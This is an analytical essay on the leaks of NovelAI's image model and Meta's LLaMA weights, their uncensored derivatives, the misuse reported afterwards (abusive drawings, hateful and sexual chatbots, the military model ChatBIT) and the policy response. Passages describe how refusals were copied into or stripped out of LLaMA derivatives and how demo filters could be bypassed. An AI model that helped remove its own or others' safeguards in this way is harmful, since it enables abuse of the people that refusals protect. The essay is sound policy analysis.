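A model trained on pictures of children and on sexual pictures may be able to combine the two and produce abusive pictures, even if its training data contained none. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI gave this as the reason for removing sexual pictures from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0. According to Fortune (2022), he told users that the company had to choose between blocking images of children and blocking pornography. NovelAI's full model was trained on drawings of both kinds. On October 4, 2022, the Taiwanese site 4Gamers reported that the most discussed pictures from the new service were its many drawings in the lolicon genre, which depicts young girls,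 often sexually.

That report appeared two days before the company announced the break-in, so it describes what paying customers were making on the official service. The leak gave the same ability to people who would not pay or did not want an account in their name. Some of them probably used it to make illegal drawings, but the number is unknown. Even a complete collection of the pictures would not give a single count of crimes, because the law on such drawings differs from country to country.

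No public court case or investigation appears to tie an abusive image to the stolen weights or to a particular derivative. The charity's figures don't separate images by the model that made them. About six in seven of the criminal images looked like photographs, and the leak is less likely to have mattered for those because NovelAI's model drew cartoons. Offenders could make realistic images with Stable Diffusion and its many openly released derivatives, so most of those images would very likely exist even if nobody had broken into Anlatan's repository.

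The case that the leak contributed to the harm is stronger for drawn images. NovelAI's model was apparently the best of its kind in late 2022, it came without safeguards, and the free alternatives may have been noticeably worse for some months. The model may also have contributed to realistic images through merges, although a merge would also need a model trained on photographs, which could often have produced the images alone. Police who seize an offender's computer could compare the model files on it with the weights that NovelAI has since published, which would be a far better guide to the leak's share of the harm than the images are.

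## Meta's LLaMA, 2023: the leak, the derivatives and their refusals

Unlike Anlatan, which sold access to NovelAI's image model but kept the weights to itself, Meta planned to give LLaMA's weights to people it approved. It announced the language model on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on 4chan. Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse requests, so the leak removed no safeguard of that kind, but Meta lost control over who held the model and on what terms. University teams and hobbyists then turned LLaMA into chatbots for a few hundred dollars each. Some of these chatbots refused requests because their makers had trained them on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT.

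### The application form and the torrent

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said that academic researchers, people attached to government and civil society organizations, and industry laboratories could apply for access to the model. Applicants filled in an online form, and Meta decided case by case and sent those it approved a link to the files. The licence allowed only non-commercial use, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Anyone could get the program for running the model, with no need to apply.

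People could already download other language models for free, including BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, but Touvron and colleagues considered none of these competitive with the best private models. Their own 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests despite being less than a tenth of its size. The leak therefore gave the public a better language model than it already had, as the NovelAI leak had done for anime image models.

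LLaMA leaked in a 4chan thread where people tried out chatbots for role-playing, but the exact day is uncertain. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* reports that a user posted the smallest and largest models on a Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be March 2. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* gives Friday, March 3. Time zones don't explain the difference, since Thursday evening in India is Thursday morning in the United States. Perhaps most people only saw the link a day later.

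The post contained a torrent, a small file that lets people download a large one in pieces from each other's computers. Someone soon proposed adding it to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, where anyone can suggest changes for Meta to accept or reject. The proposal presented the torrent as a way to save bandwidth and put it next to Meta's application form, which Tech Newsday interpreted as mocking the approval process. A second proposal linked to a different set of weights. Visitors can read proposals that haven't been accepted, so for a while Meta's page led people to the leak.

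A developer who posts as shawwn told The Verge on March 6 that one of the torrent's files contained a working download link, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, but the link delivered files from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. At 16 bits per weight, all four models total about 235 GB, which would take about 18 minutes to download at that speed. This fits shawwn's account of having the model ready to try within half an hour.

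shawwn doubted that a Meta employee was responsible and thought the company could identify the leaker by matching the link against its list of approved applicants. That was a guess about Meta's records, and Meta does not appear to have named anyone. The link is still good evidence that the weights got out through the application process and not through a break-in.

Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people "have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the scheme as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research.

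### Takedown requests

Meta shut off the leaker's link less than two hours after shawwn made it public. About 90 minutes later, shawwn had put a full copy on a commercial storage service. More than 140,000 people viewed the post announcing it, and shawwn assumed thousands of them had downloaded the model.

Hugging Face's *Takedown notices* lists the earliest formal request on record, from Meta and dated March 6. Vice quotes a notice that described the posting of the model as copyright infringement or "improper/unauthorized use". Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, warned users not to upload the weights.

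On March 20 Meta (2023) complained to GitHub, through a contractor, about a project that helped people download LLaMA. GitHub users can copy a whole project with one click, and the contractor wrote that most of the copies infringed as much as the original did. GitHub therefore applied the notice to all 403 copies. The removals did not delete the weights, because the project was a download program and the weights were stored elsewhere.

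Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reported that GitHub restored the project after the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright, and that Meta apparently took no further legal action. US law lets a website restore material after a counter-notice unless the complainant sues, so Meta would have had to go to court to keep the project offline.

A lawsuit would have been risky for Meta because a court might have decided that it had no copyright in the weights. Copyright protects what people create, and a training program, not a person, calculated LLaMA's weights from other people's text. Plagiarism Today adds that commentators saw an irony in Meta using copyrighted works without permission and then claiming copyright in the result.

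Even a victory in court would not have recalled the model, which was passing directly between users' computers as NovelAI's had.

Meta's application form stayed in use after the leak. On April 5 Justine (2023), writing about improvements to llama.cpp, told new users to request access from Meta. By then the form could stop only people who cared about the licence. In the first days after the leak, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution had complained to CyberScoop that LLaMA was still fairly closed to the public but open to "every malicious actor that seeks it out".

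### A base model with no refusals to lose

LLaMA continued text and did not converse. A user who wanted an explanation of relativity, shawwn said, had to begin "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish the sentence. A leaked memo by a Google researcher, published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), similarly notes that LLaMA had no training for instructions or conversation and no reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers people prefer.

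In a single experiment, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model on instructions to make it better at following them. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. The paper doesn't report training the model to refuse any requests. Meta filtered its training text to remove duplicates, pages in unwanted languages and low-quality writing, but the paper mentions no filter for dangerous knowledge.

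So the weights contained neither refusals nor deliberate gaps. The two safeguards that the leak defeated, the approval process and the licence, were both outside the file. The licence still bound the people who had agreed to it but, as with SDXL 0.9, it is doubtful whether it bound people who had never seen it.

Before releasing LLaMA, Meta measured how toxic and how truthful its writing was. In the toxicity test, the model continued about 100,000 opening passages, and an outside program scored each result from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). In a second round, each prompt asked for a polite, respectful and unbiased continuation. The truthfulness test used questions designed to draw out common falsehoods.

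| Model size | Toxicity | Toxicity when asked to be polite | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.106 | 0.081 | 33% |
| 13 billion | 0.104 | 0.095 | 47% |
| 33 billion | 0.107 | 0.087 | 52% |
| 65 billion | 0.128 | 0.141 | 57% |

Asking the models to be polite made the three smaller ones less toxic but the largest more toxic. Touvron and colleagues also found that toxicity rose with size, although the three smaller models scored nearly the same and most of the increase came from the largest. They considered the scores comparable to published ones, such as 0.087 for DeepMind's Chinchilla, but warned that different papers had run the test differently. On the truthfulness questions, even the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA did much better than the largest GPT-3, which answered only 28% truthfully.

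To test for bias, Meta's researchers gave the largest LLaMA model pairs of sentences, one of which expressed a stereotype, and checked which it assigned a higher probability. An unbiased model would score the stereotype higher half the time. LLaMA did so 66.6% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-3 (67.2%) and Meta's earlier OPT model (69.5%). It did worst on sexual orientation, at 81.0%, and religion, at 79.0%, where it was ten points above OPT.

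In another test, the models had to identify which person in a sentence a pronoun referred to. The largest model got 72.1% right for "he", "him" and "his", but only 63.3% when the man had a job held mostly by women.

By these measures LLaMA was an ordinary model for its time. The paper says the tests are not enough to understand the model's risks. None of them checked whether LLaMA would help with spam, fraud or malware, risks that the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) raised with Meta that June.

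### Versions for ordinary computers

Many early users of LLaMA thought it was bad. shawwn blamed the settings in Meta's program, which let the model repeat itself endlessly and choose its words too randomly. With different settings, shawwn found it close to GPT-3.

Shrinking the model took a few days. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, records that on March 11 someone ran a 4-bit copy of the smallest LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card. It took 10 seconds to generate each token, so a 100-word answer would have taken over 20 minutes. An easy installer for home computers came out the next day. On March 13 a Pixel 6 phone generated one token every 26 seconds, and by March 14 an older phone was generating one every second.

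These dates help check the timeline in the Google memo. The memo dates the first practical version for a laptop, by Georgi Gerganov, to March 18. But the Raspberry Pi and the phone ran Gerganov's program, llama.cpp, so a working version existed at least a week earlier. The memo also dates Vicuna's release to March 19, 11 days before the date on Vicuna's own announcement. The memo was written to argue that outsiders were overtaking Google, and that argument didn't depend on exact dates. It is useful for the order of events and the costs, but the original announcements are more reliable for dates.

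### Alpaca and its public demo

On March 13, ten or eleven days after the leak, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that followed instructions. To make it, they took 175 tasks written by people and had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT, write more in the same style and answer them. This produced 52,000 training examples for less than $500 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023).

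Fine-tuning Alpaca took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. Meta had used 82,432 GPU-hours to train the base model, about 3,400 times as many. A week earlier, shawwn had guessed that it might take up to two years for someone to give LLaMA the training that had turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT. Alpaca's simpler method, imitating another model's answers, worked well enough.

Alpaca's five student authors judged its answers against those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The students acknowledged that this small test, on tasks such as writing emails, might be too narrow. Alpaca also made up facts, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, a status the city lost in 1974.

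Taori and colleagues let the public try Alpaca on a website with three safeguards. A filter used OpenAI's moderation service to catch harmful content. A watermark put a statistical pattern into the model's choice of words, so that a program could recognize the text with some probability. The terms of use banned commercial use. All three were part of the website, and the team acknowledged that people could bypass them by running the weights or training their own version.

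They took the demo down on March 21. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) quotes their reasons as "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". The code remained public, so people could still make a version without the demo's filter and watermark. The memo credits another developer, Eric Wang, with a method that did Alpaca's training within hours on a single gaming card.

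Taori and colleagues conceded that publishing the recipe would help people with bad intentions, but judged that the benefits to research were greater. They argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add very little risk because the recipe was so simple. That seems right, since following it cost under $600, but it means that the important decision was whether to publish the recipe. They held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance.

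### Vicuna and the GPT-4 grades

Vicuna followed on March 30. LMSYS, a group from five universities, made it by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a sharing website. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the cost at around $300 for the 13-billion-parameter model and $140 for the 7-billion one. The group had cut these costs from about $1,000 and $500 by renting spare computing capacity at a discount and restarting whenever the owner took it back. The conversations were free, whereas data had been most of Alpaca's cost.

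LMSYS had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, grade the chatbots' answers to 80 questions in eight categories. For each question, GPT-4 compared Vicuna's answer with one other model's and scored both out of 10. The totals, out of 800, were as follows.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total against it | Opponent's score if ChatGPT = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 68% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 76% |
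| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 93% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 100% |

Vicuna's own score on this scale is 638 ÷ 693, or 92%. The other percentages take one more step, because GPT-4 never compared LLaMA, Alpaca or Bard directly with ChatGPT. LLaMA got 513 ÷ 694 of Vicuna's total, and Vicuna got 92% of ChatGPT's, so

(513 ÷ 694) × (638 ÷ 693) = 0.68

This works only if GPT-4 grades consistently whatever the opponent, and it didn't. Vicuna's total was 704 against Alpaca but 638, almost a tenth lower, against ChatGPT, a stronger model. Dividing the raw totals instead would give LLaMA 74% and Alpaca 84%.

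LLaMA-13B's score of 68% is also oddly high for a model that had never learned to answer questions. The remaining 32 points have to cover almost the whole difference between a raw base model and ChatGPT, so Vicuna's 92% doesn't mean that it was nine-tenths as capable as ChatGPT.

GPT-4 may also have favored Vicuna's style, because Vicuna had learned to write like ChatGPT, which came from the same company as GPT-4. LMSYS noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers about coding and mathematics, which were among Vicuna's weak points. The group called the whole test "fun and non-scientific", a warning people can easily leave out when they repeat the 92% figure.

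The ranking of LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna is better supported than the percentages. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to each of the other two on more than 90% of the questions, a margin too large for slightly uneven grading to explain. The memo's author also called the method "suspect" but thought Vicuna was clearly better than what came before.

### The successors

After Vicuna, new versions came out every week or two. The table lists the main ones from the three months after the leak. The costs for GPT4All and Koala come from the Google memo.

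| Date in 2023 | Model | What was new | Reported training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 13 | Alpaca (7 billion) | Followed instructions | Under $600, including data |
| March 25 | GPT4All | Came with a collection of other models | $100 |
| March 28 | LLaMA-Adapter | Could work with pictures as well as text | One hour of training |
| March 30 | Vicuna (13 billion) | Held longer conversations | About $300 |
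| April 3 | Koala | Used only freely available data | $100 |
| April 15 | Open Assistant | Came with public data for RLHF | Not given |
| May | The largest model by Dettmers and colleagues (65 billion) | Fine-tuned the largest LLaMA on one GPU | 24 GPU-hours |

The costs exclude staff time, failed attempts and the base model, but a student could still have afforded any of the versions whose cost is given in dollars.

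Koala and Open Assistant used human judges, which avoids the problems with using GPT-4 as a judge. The memo reports that users preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time, and chose Open Assistant over ChatGPT 48.3% of the time. The Koala figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts ties in Koala's favour. People who judge a single answer also may not check whether it is true. The memo's claim that the best versions were "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" fits how they sounded in short conversations, but Vicuna's makers wrote that the model was poor at reasoning and mathematics.

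### Approved copies and leaked copies

The memo says that much of this work used the leaked weights, but its author had no obvious way of knowing this, because a leaked copy is identical to an approved one. The two best-known teams very likely had permission from Meta. Taori and colleagues don't say where their copy came from, but they worked at a university, which made them eligible, and they asked Meta for advice about releasing their own weights, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had used a leaked copy. The Vicuna team came from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and a university in Abu Dhabi, and limited its model to non-commercial use.

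If so, Alpaca and Vicuna would probably have appeared at about the same time without the leak. But only people Meta had approved could have run Vicuna on their own machines. To comply with Meta's licence, LMSYS released the model as a set of differences from LLaMA's weights, which users had to add to the original files.

The leak mattered more for people outside universities and laboratories. They could compress the model, run it at home and train their own versions without asking permission. They could also use Vicuna and other people's adapters, which required the original weights.

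The memo argues that adapters are independent of Meta's licence because people can share them separately from the weights. But Taori and colleagues wrote that Alpaca, being based on LLaMA, necessarily inherits its ban on commercial use. They also noted that OpenAI's terms forbade using its answers to build a competitor. The memo's argument may hold for the adapter file alone, but anyone who runs the adapter must combine it with Meta's weights. In practice the question mattered mainly to companies because, as the memo observes, nobody was going to prosecute individuals for using LLaMA at home.

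Without the leak, other base models would have partly taken LLaMA's place. On March 28 the chip company Cerebras released models it had trained from scratch, and Open Assistant's makers showed that their data also worked with Pythia-12B, which anyone could legally download. These models were weaker than the best LLaMA models. Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for general download that July, so the leak gave the public a model of LLaMA's quality roughly four and a half months early.

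### Refusals copied from ChatGPT

Taori and colleagues wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures for Alpaca. LMSYS wrote that it had not done enough to guarantee Vicuna's safety, and it used OpenAI's moderation service to block bad requests to its own public demo. Yet these models sometimes refused requests in the way ChatGPT did.

They had picked this up from their training examples. LMSYS trained Vicuna to predict the chatbot's side of each conversation, word by word. In the usual form of such training, the computer adjusts the weights to reduce

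−Σ log p(wₜ | everything before wₜ)

where wₜ is the next word (strictly, token) that ChatGPT actually wrote and p is the probability the model gave it. The sum covers only ChatGPT's words and skips the user's. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the total; at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Suppose a user had asked for something harmful and ChatGPT had apologized and declined. The model could lower its total only by making an apology more likely after that kind of question. The calculation treats a refusal like a recipe or a poem, as one more answer to imitate.

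OpenAI's safety training thus reached LLaMA through text that OpenAI's models had written, without anyone copying their weights. The transfer was probably incomplete. Vicuna could learn to refuse only the kinds of request that people had tried on ChatGPT and then chosen to share. LMSYS also removed some inappropriate conversations, and may have lost some refusals with them. Alpaca likely learned fewer refusals, because its 52,000 tasks were generated from 175 mostly everyday ones, so few would have made OpenAI's model refuse.

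By mid-May 2023, about ten weeks after the leak and six weeks after Vicuna's release, hobbyists had published versions of LLaMA trained on conversations like Vicuna's but without the refusals. Meta had never trained the base model to refuse requests, so these versions did not break a safeguard of Meta's, and anyone who had the base model could choose whether to add refusals.

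## After the LLaMA leak: predicted misuse, recorded misuse and the official response

When LLaMA leaked in March 2023, some people in the AI industry predicted a wave of personalized spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). Two US senators repeated the warning to Meta that June. Reporters and researchers later linked LLaMA mostly to other kinds of misuse: hateful chatbots, sexual chatbots and ChatBIT, a Chinese military research project. Meta let almost anyone download its next model, Llama 2, and the US government has so far chosen not to restrict the publication of weights.

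### The predictions of March 2023

After the leak, Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, tweeted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing" (quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact*). Ordinary spam sends the same text to millions of people, but a language model can write a different message for each target, mentioning an employer or a recent purchase. Meta could not cut off a scammer who had a leaked copy of the model.

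The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that the predicted wave of malicious use would come. In AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, posted ten days after Meta announced the model, they wrote that people had been able to use GPT-J, a slightly weaker model, for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use of such models outside a research study. They didn't think it was going unreported, because many cases of non-malicious misuse had been reported. Students were cheating on homework, machine-written stories had swamped a science-fiction magazine, and the news site CNET had published investment advice full of errors.

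Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argued that text already cost scammers little, and that the hard part was finding the few people who would fall for the scam. They cited a paper by Cormac Herley, who claimed that some scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. They later added an objection from Jenna Burrell, who drew on years of fieldwork to argue that scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. If Burrell is right, convincing prose helps scammers, and a free model that writes it is more useful to them than Narayanan and Kapoor first thought. They also conceded that a model's ability to hold a personalized conversation was probably a bigger threat than cheap text, a concern close to Ladish's.

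Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months. When a colleague asked whether malicious users might just be harder to catch, they replied that software for detecting machine-written text works fairly well on large collections. That answer is better for public posts than for private emails, and such software usually can't tell which model wrote a text. A lack of reports is therefore decent evidence against misuse on a huge scale but weak evidence against it on a small scale.

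There appears to be no public record of a spam or phishing campaign that used LLaMA, but the prediction came partly true with another model. In July 2023 the email security company SlashNext said that WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised to criminals for writing phishing emails, was based on GPT-J.

### The senators' letter of June 6, 2023

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg three months after the leak. They accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without meaningfully assessing what would happen if it spread, and of publishing few details about safety beyond measurements of bias. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak, the model's spread and its abuse.

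They had a point about predictability. Narayanan and Kapoor's post put the number of people with access in the thousands and concluded that at least one of them was very likely to leak the model. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of leaking a file, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As an illustration, if 2,000 people each independently had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 86%. With 50 people, it would be 5%. The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, but the company does not appear to have published the answer.

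The senators compared LLaMA with ChatGPT on a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA, they wrote, produced the note, as well as other answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. They were right that LLaMA had no trained refusals, but they were comparing a base model to a finished product with OpenAI's safety training and filters. They didn't explain how they had run the test or whether they had used LLaMA itself or a derivative that followed instructions. The note is also a poor measure of danger, because a real son in trouble could send the same one, and a scammer might well have got it from ChatGPT by not mentioning the pretence.

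The senators cited only two things that had already happened with LLaMA. People had used it to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its Alpaca demo over incorrect and troubling answers. According to the headline of the Vice article they cited for the Tinder example, people were only "trying" to improve their matches this way. Automated flirting deceives the person at the other end, but the senators didn't identify anyone who had lost money or come to other harm. Alpaca's mistakes weren't misuse, since a chatbot can give wrong answers to people who use it as intended. Neither example involved spam, fraud or malware, the first three harms on the senators' list.

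The rest of the senators' evidence came from other models: deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion, and malware, phishing and financial fraud involving ChatGPT. The ChatGPT cases weaken the argument somewhat, because OpenAI's control over its model had not prevented them. The senators answered that a company can update a central model after abuse, but not one that has spread. They also granted that researchers can do things with a full copy of a model that they can't do through a hosted service, and that leaving AI to a few companies could stifle competition.

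They gave Meta nine days to answer eight sets of questions. In one, they asked what Meta had done to track LLaMA's use in fraud and spam on its own platforms. Scammers use Facebook and WhatsApp heavily, so Meta was perhaps better placed than anyone to carry out Narayanan and Kapoor's test. No reply from Meta appears to be public. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told employees that Meta remained committed to open science.

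VentureBeat also collected objections from people who welcomed wider access. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, argued that spammers had far cheaper ways to write their messages. His company, Together, was making an open copy of LLaMA's training data and so had a stake in the dispute, but Narayanan and Kapoor had reached much the same view. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, but he considered its release an acceptable risk because the model was smaller and weaker than the best private ones.

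Manning added that LLaMA had made little difference to the spread of language models, since anyone could now download Falcon, a better model from Abu Dhabi. But Falcon came out in late May, so for nearly three months LLaMA was probably the best model the public could download.

### Misuse linked to LLaMA

A good record of misuse has to show that the model was LLaMA or one of its derivatives and that someone was harmed. In most known cases, the evidence about which model was used is better than the evidence of harm.

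| Reported use | Evidence that LLaMA was involved | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Tinder conversations | Fair: one news article | Weak: deception, but no known victim |
| Racist and antisemitic chatbots | Weak: anonymous posts and screenshots | Weak: hateful text, but no known effect on anyone |
| Sexual chatbots | Good: an interview with the maker of one | Disputed: violent fantasies about invented characters |
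| ChatBIT | Good: its developers' own paper | None: no confirmed military use |

Users on 4chan altered LLaMA to make hateful chatbots. Siegel (2023), in *‘RedPilled AI’*, described screenshots in which these chatbots produced claims that Jews control the flow of information and seek world domination. Users also made chatbots that played racial and political caricatures or wrote stories of extreme violence. Siegel estimated that users had substantially modified the model within two weeks of the leak.

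A screenshot is weak evidence of which model generated a text, and some of these users also used Character.AI, a hosted chatbot service. Siegel did not know how they had altered LLaMA. They may not have needed to alter it, because a base model will often continue an antisemitic passage if the user supplies the opening. LLaMA's weights contained no built-in safety features, although some users boasted of getting around them.

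Siegel feared that such chatbots would draw people further into extremism, but did not identify anyone radicalized by one. Siegel also suggested that the models get better at producing this material with use. That is wrong for a model on a home computer, whose weights stay the same until someone trains it again. Another of Siegel's examples, an "uncensored" derivative that could advise people on joining the Islamic State, is evidence of the model's capability rather than of actual misuse.

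In June 2023 The Washington Post reported on sexual chatbots built with LLaMA. Its main example, which Futurism summarized, was "Allie", a chatbot that poses as an 18-year-old woman and sometimes acts out fantasies of rape and abuse. Allie's maker told the newspaper that commercial chatbots were too heavily censored. Meta connected one LLaMA derivative to the leak by saying that it came from outside the company's approval process. That derivative appeared in video tutorials on making uncensored chatbots.

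The harm is harder to judge. Allie's maker thought nothing could be safer than written role-play with a computer. An invented adult is not a victim, but people disagree about whether such fantasies encourage real violence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 578* calls the case "alleged" and is based on the one newspaper report.

Developers soon no longer needed the leaked weights to build this kind of chatbot. Fortune described a company that started a sexual chat service in July 2023 using Llama 2, which Meta had just published. Some of the site's characters were minors. The company charged from $5 a month, and its founder said its revenue was more than $1 million a year.

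### ChatBIT

In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot from a Llama model. Two worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others were at civilian universities.

The team's paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), had appeared that June. The team wanted a model that could help analysts with open-source intelligence, which means information from public material such as news and research papers. They found that general-purpose models made up too much to be reliable, so they gathered about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on them.

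In their comparison, ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher than Vicuna-13B, the LLaMA derivative from LMSYS, on four measures that all count how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A wrong answer can score well on such measures. If the reference is "the laboratory is in Maryland", the wrong answer "the laboratory is in Virginia" scores 80% on single words, because four of the five match, and 75% on pairs of neighbouring words. ChatBIT may have gained its few points partly by learning the style of military reference answers.

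*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) gives two examples from the ChatBIT paper. ChatBIT correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna did not. ChatBIT also gave the more thorough answer to a question about two measures for evaluating weapons. Both examples favor ChatBIT, but its developers chose them.

Pomfret and Pang also wrote that ChatBIT beat models roughly 90% as capable as "ChatGPT-4". The 90% figure almost certainly comes from the announcement of Vicuna, which compared Vicuna with the weaker ChatGPT, so beating Vicuna was a much smaller achievement than their wording suggests.

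Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta, dismissed ChatBIT for a different reason, calling its 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But this compares fine-tuning with training a base model. The Chinese team needed so little data because Meta had already trained the base model, and the developers of Vicuna and Alpaca had used even fewer examples. Pineau's doubt about how much the team had achieved still seems fair, given the small gains over Vicuna.

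Zhang and colleagues hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, simulated training and command decisions. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put it into service. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) warned that developers of such tools probably have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work.

### The base model

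ChatBIT was very probably built on the first LLaMA, which leaked, and not on Llama 2, which Meta published, though accounts differ. Zhang and colleagues' abstract names LLaMA-13B in both Chinese and English. An early version of the Reuters story, which Pakistan Today carried, has "an earlier Llama 13B". The later version has "Llama 2 13B" but dates that model's release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out.

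Cheung's analysis contains a similar contradiction. It links the base model to Llama 2 but cites Meta's February 2023 paper and says the training text was one trillion tokens. That figure is correct for the first 13-billion-parameter model, but Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. Haver gives the base model as Llama 13B, as does The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) gives Llama-2-13b, possibly following the later Reuters wording.

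A little doubt remains, because the researchers could have shortened "Llama 2" to "Llama". The comparison with Vicuna doesn't resolve this, since LMSYS made versions of Vicuna from both generations. Comparing ChatBIT's weights with those of the two candidates could help, but its developers do not appear to have released them.

ChatBIT could have come from the leak only if it was built on the first LLaMA rather than Llama 2. In that case, the team had either Meta's approval or an unauthorized copy. Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, so they could have applied to Meta as academics. A leaked copy seems more likely, given the military purpose and how easy one was to find, but the abstract doesn't include the source of the file.

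How the team got the model also affects which rules applied. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorized and broke its acceptable use policy, which bans military uses. Meta introduced that policy with Llama 2, and a team that used a leaked copy of the first model might never have agreed to any of Meta's terms. Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers", and they look even weaker when the user never accepted them. Meta objected more to the PLA using its models than to military use in general. Within days of the Reuters report, it was letting US military contractors work with Llama (Fortune, 2024).

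Even if the researchers used leaked weights, they could probably have built ChatBIT without them. By the time their paper appeared, Llama 2 had been available for 11 months. Researchers at AVIC, a Chinese state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 for radar-jamming simulations. Haver thought the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely also adapted Chinese models, including Alibaba's and DeepSeek's. If the team trained ChatBIT before July 2023, the leak may have given them a few months' head start.

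### Llama 2 and the reports of 2024

Meta published Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter. Fortune (2023) described it as a model for developers to download and customize. Users had to accept a licence but no longer had to persuade Meta that they were doing research. Companies could use the model commercially without separate permission unless their services had more than 700 million users.

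Each size came in a base version and a chat version. Meta trained the chat version for safety, using more than a million human comparisons of answers and over 350 people who tried to provoke harmful ones. Every copy of the chat version was trained to refuse harmful requests, but someone who wanted a model without those refusals could download the base version.

Meta does not appear to have said whether the leak influenced this decision. The leak may have made openness look more attractive, since Meta had already lost control of the first model and outsiders had improved it for free. But the senators noted in their letter that Meta's chief AI scientist already considered open models key to the company's commercial success, so Meta might well have published Llama 2 anyway.

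In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that named the removal of a model's safeguards as a security risk of publishing weights. The order also commissioned a study from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications and information policy. The agency's July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but also too little to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, judge it against thresholds, and restrict access to certain models if the evidence warranted it. LLaMA's record fits the finding that there was too little evidence for restrictions, because 16 months of public access had produced few well-documented harms.

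Two months earlier RAND, a US research institute, had published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues, on how developers can protect weights they want to keep private. The report listed 38 ways an attacker could gain access to a model and proposed five levels of security. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought no company could reach the fifth level at the time without help from the national security community.

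RAND's advice included keeping weights on a small number of systems and limiting how many people can reach them, which lowers *n* in the formula above. Meta deliberately sent complete copies of LLaMA to outsiders, so even perfect security on its own servers would not have prevented the leak. The advice better suits a company like Anlatan, which meant to keep NovelAI's model to itself.

### US policy in late 2026

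US policy still treats open-weight models leniently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, and endorsed open-weight AI in its AI Action Plan in July.

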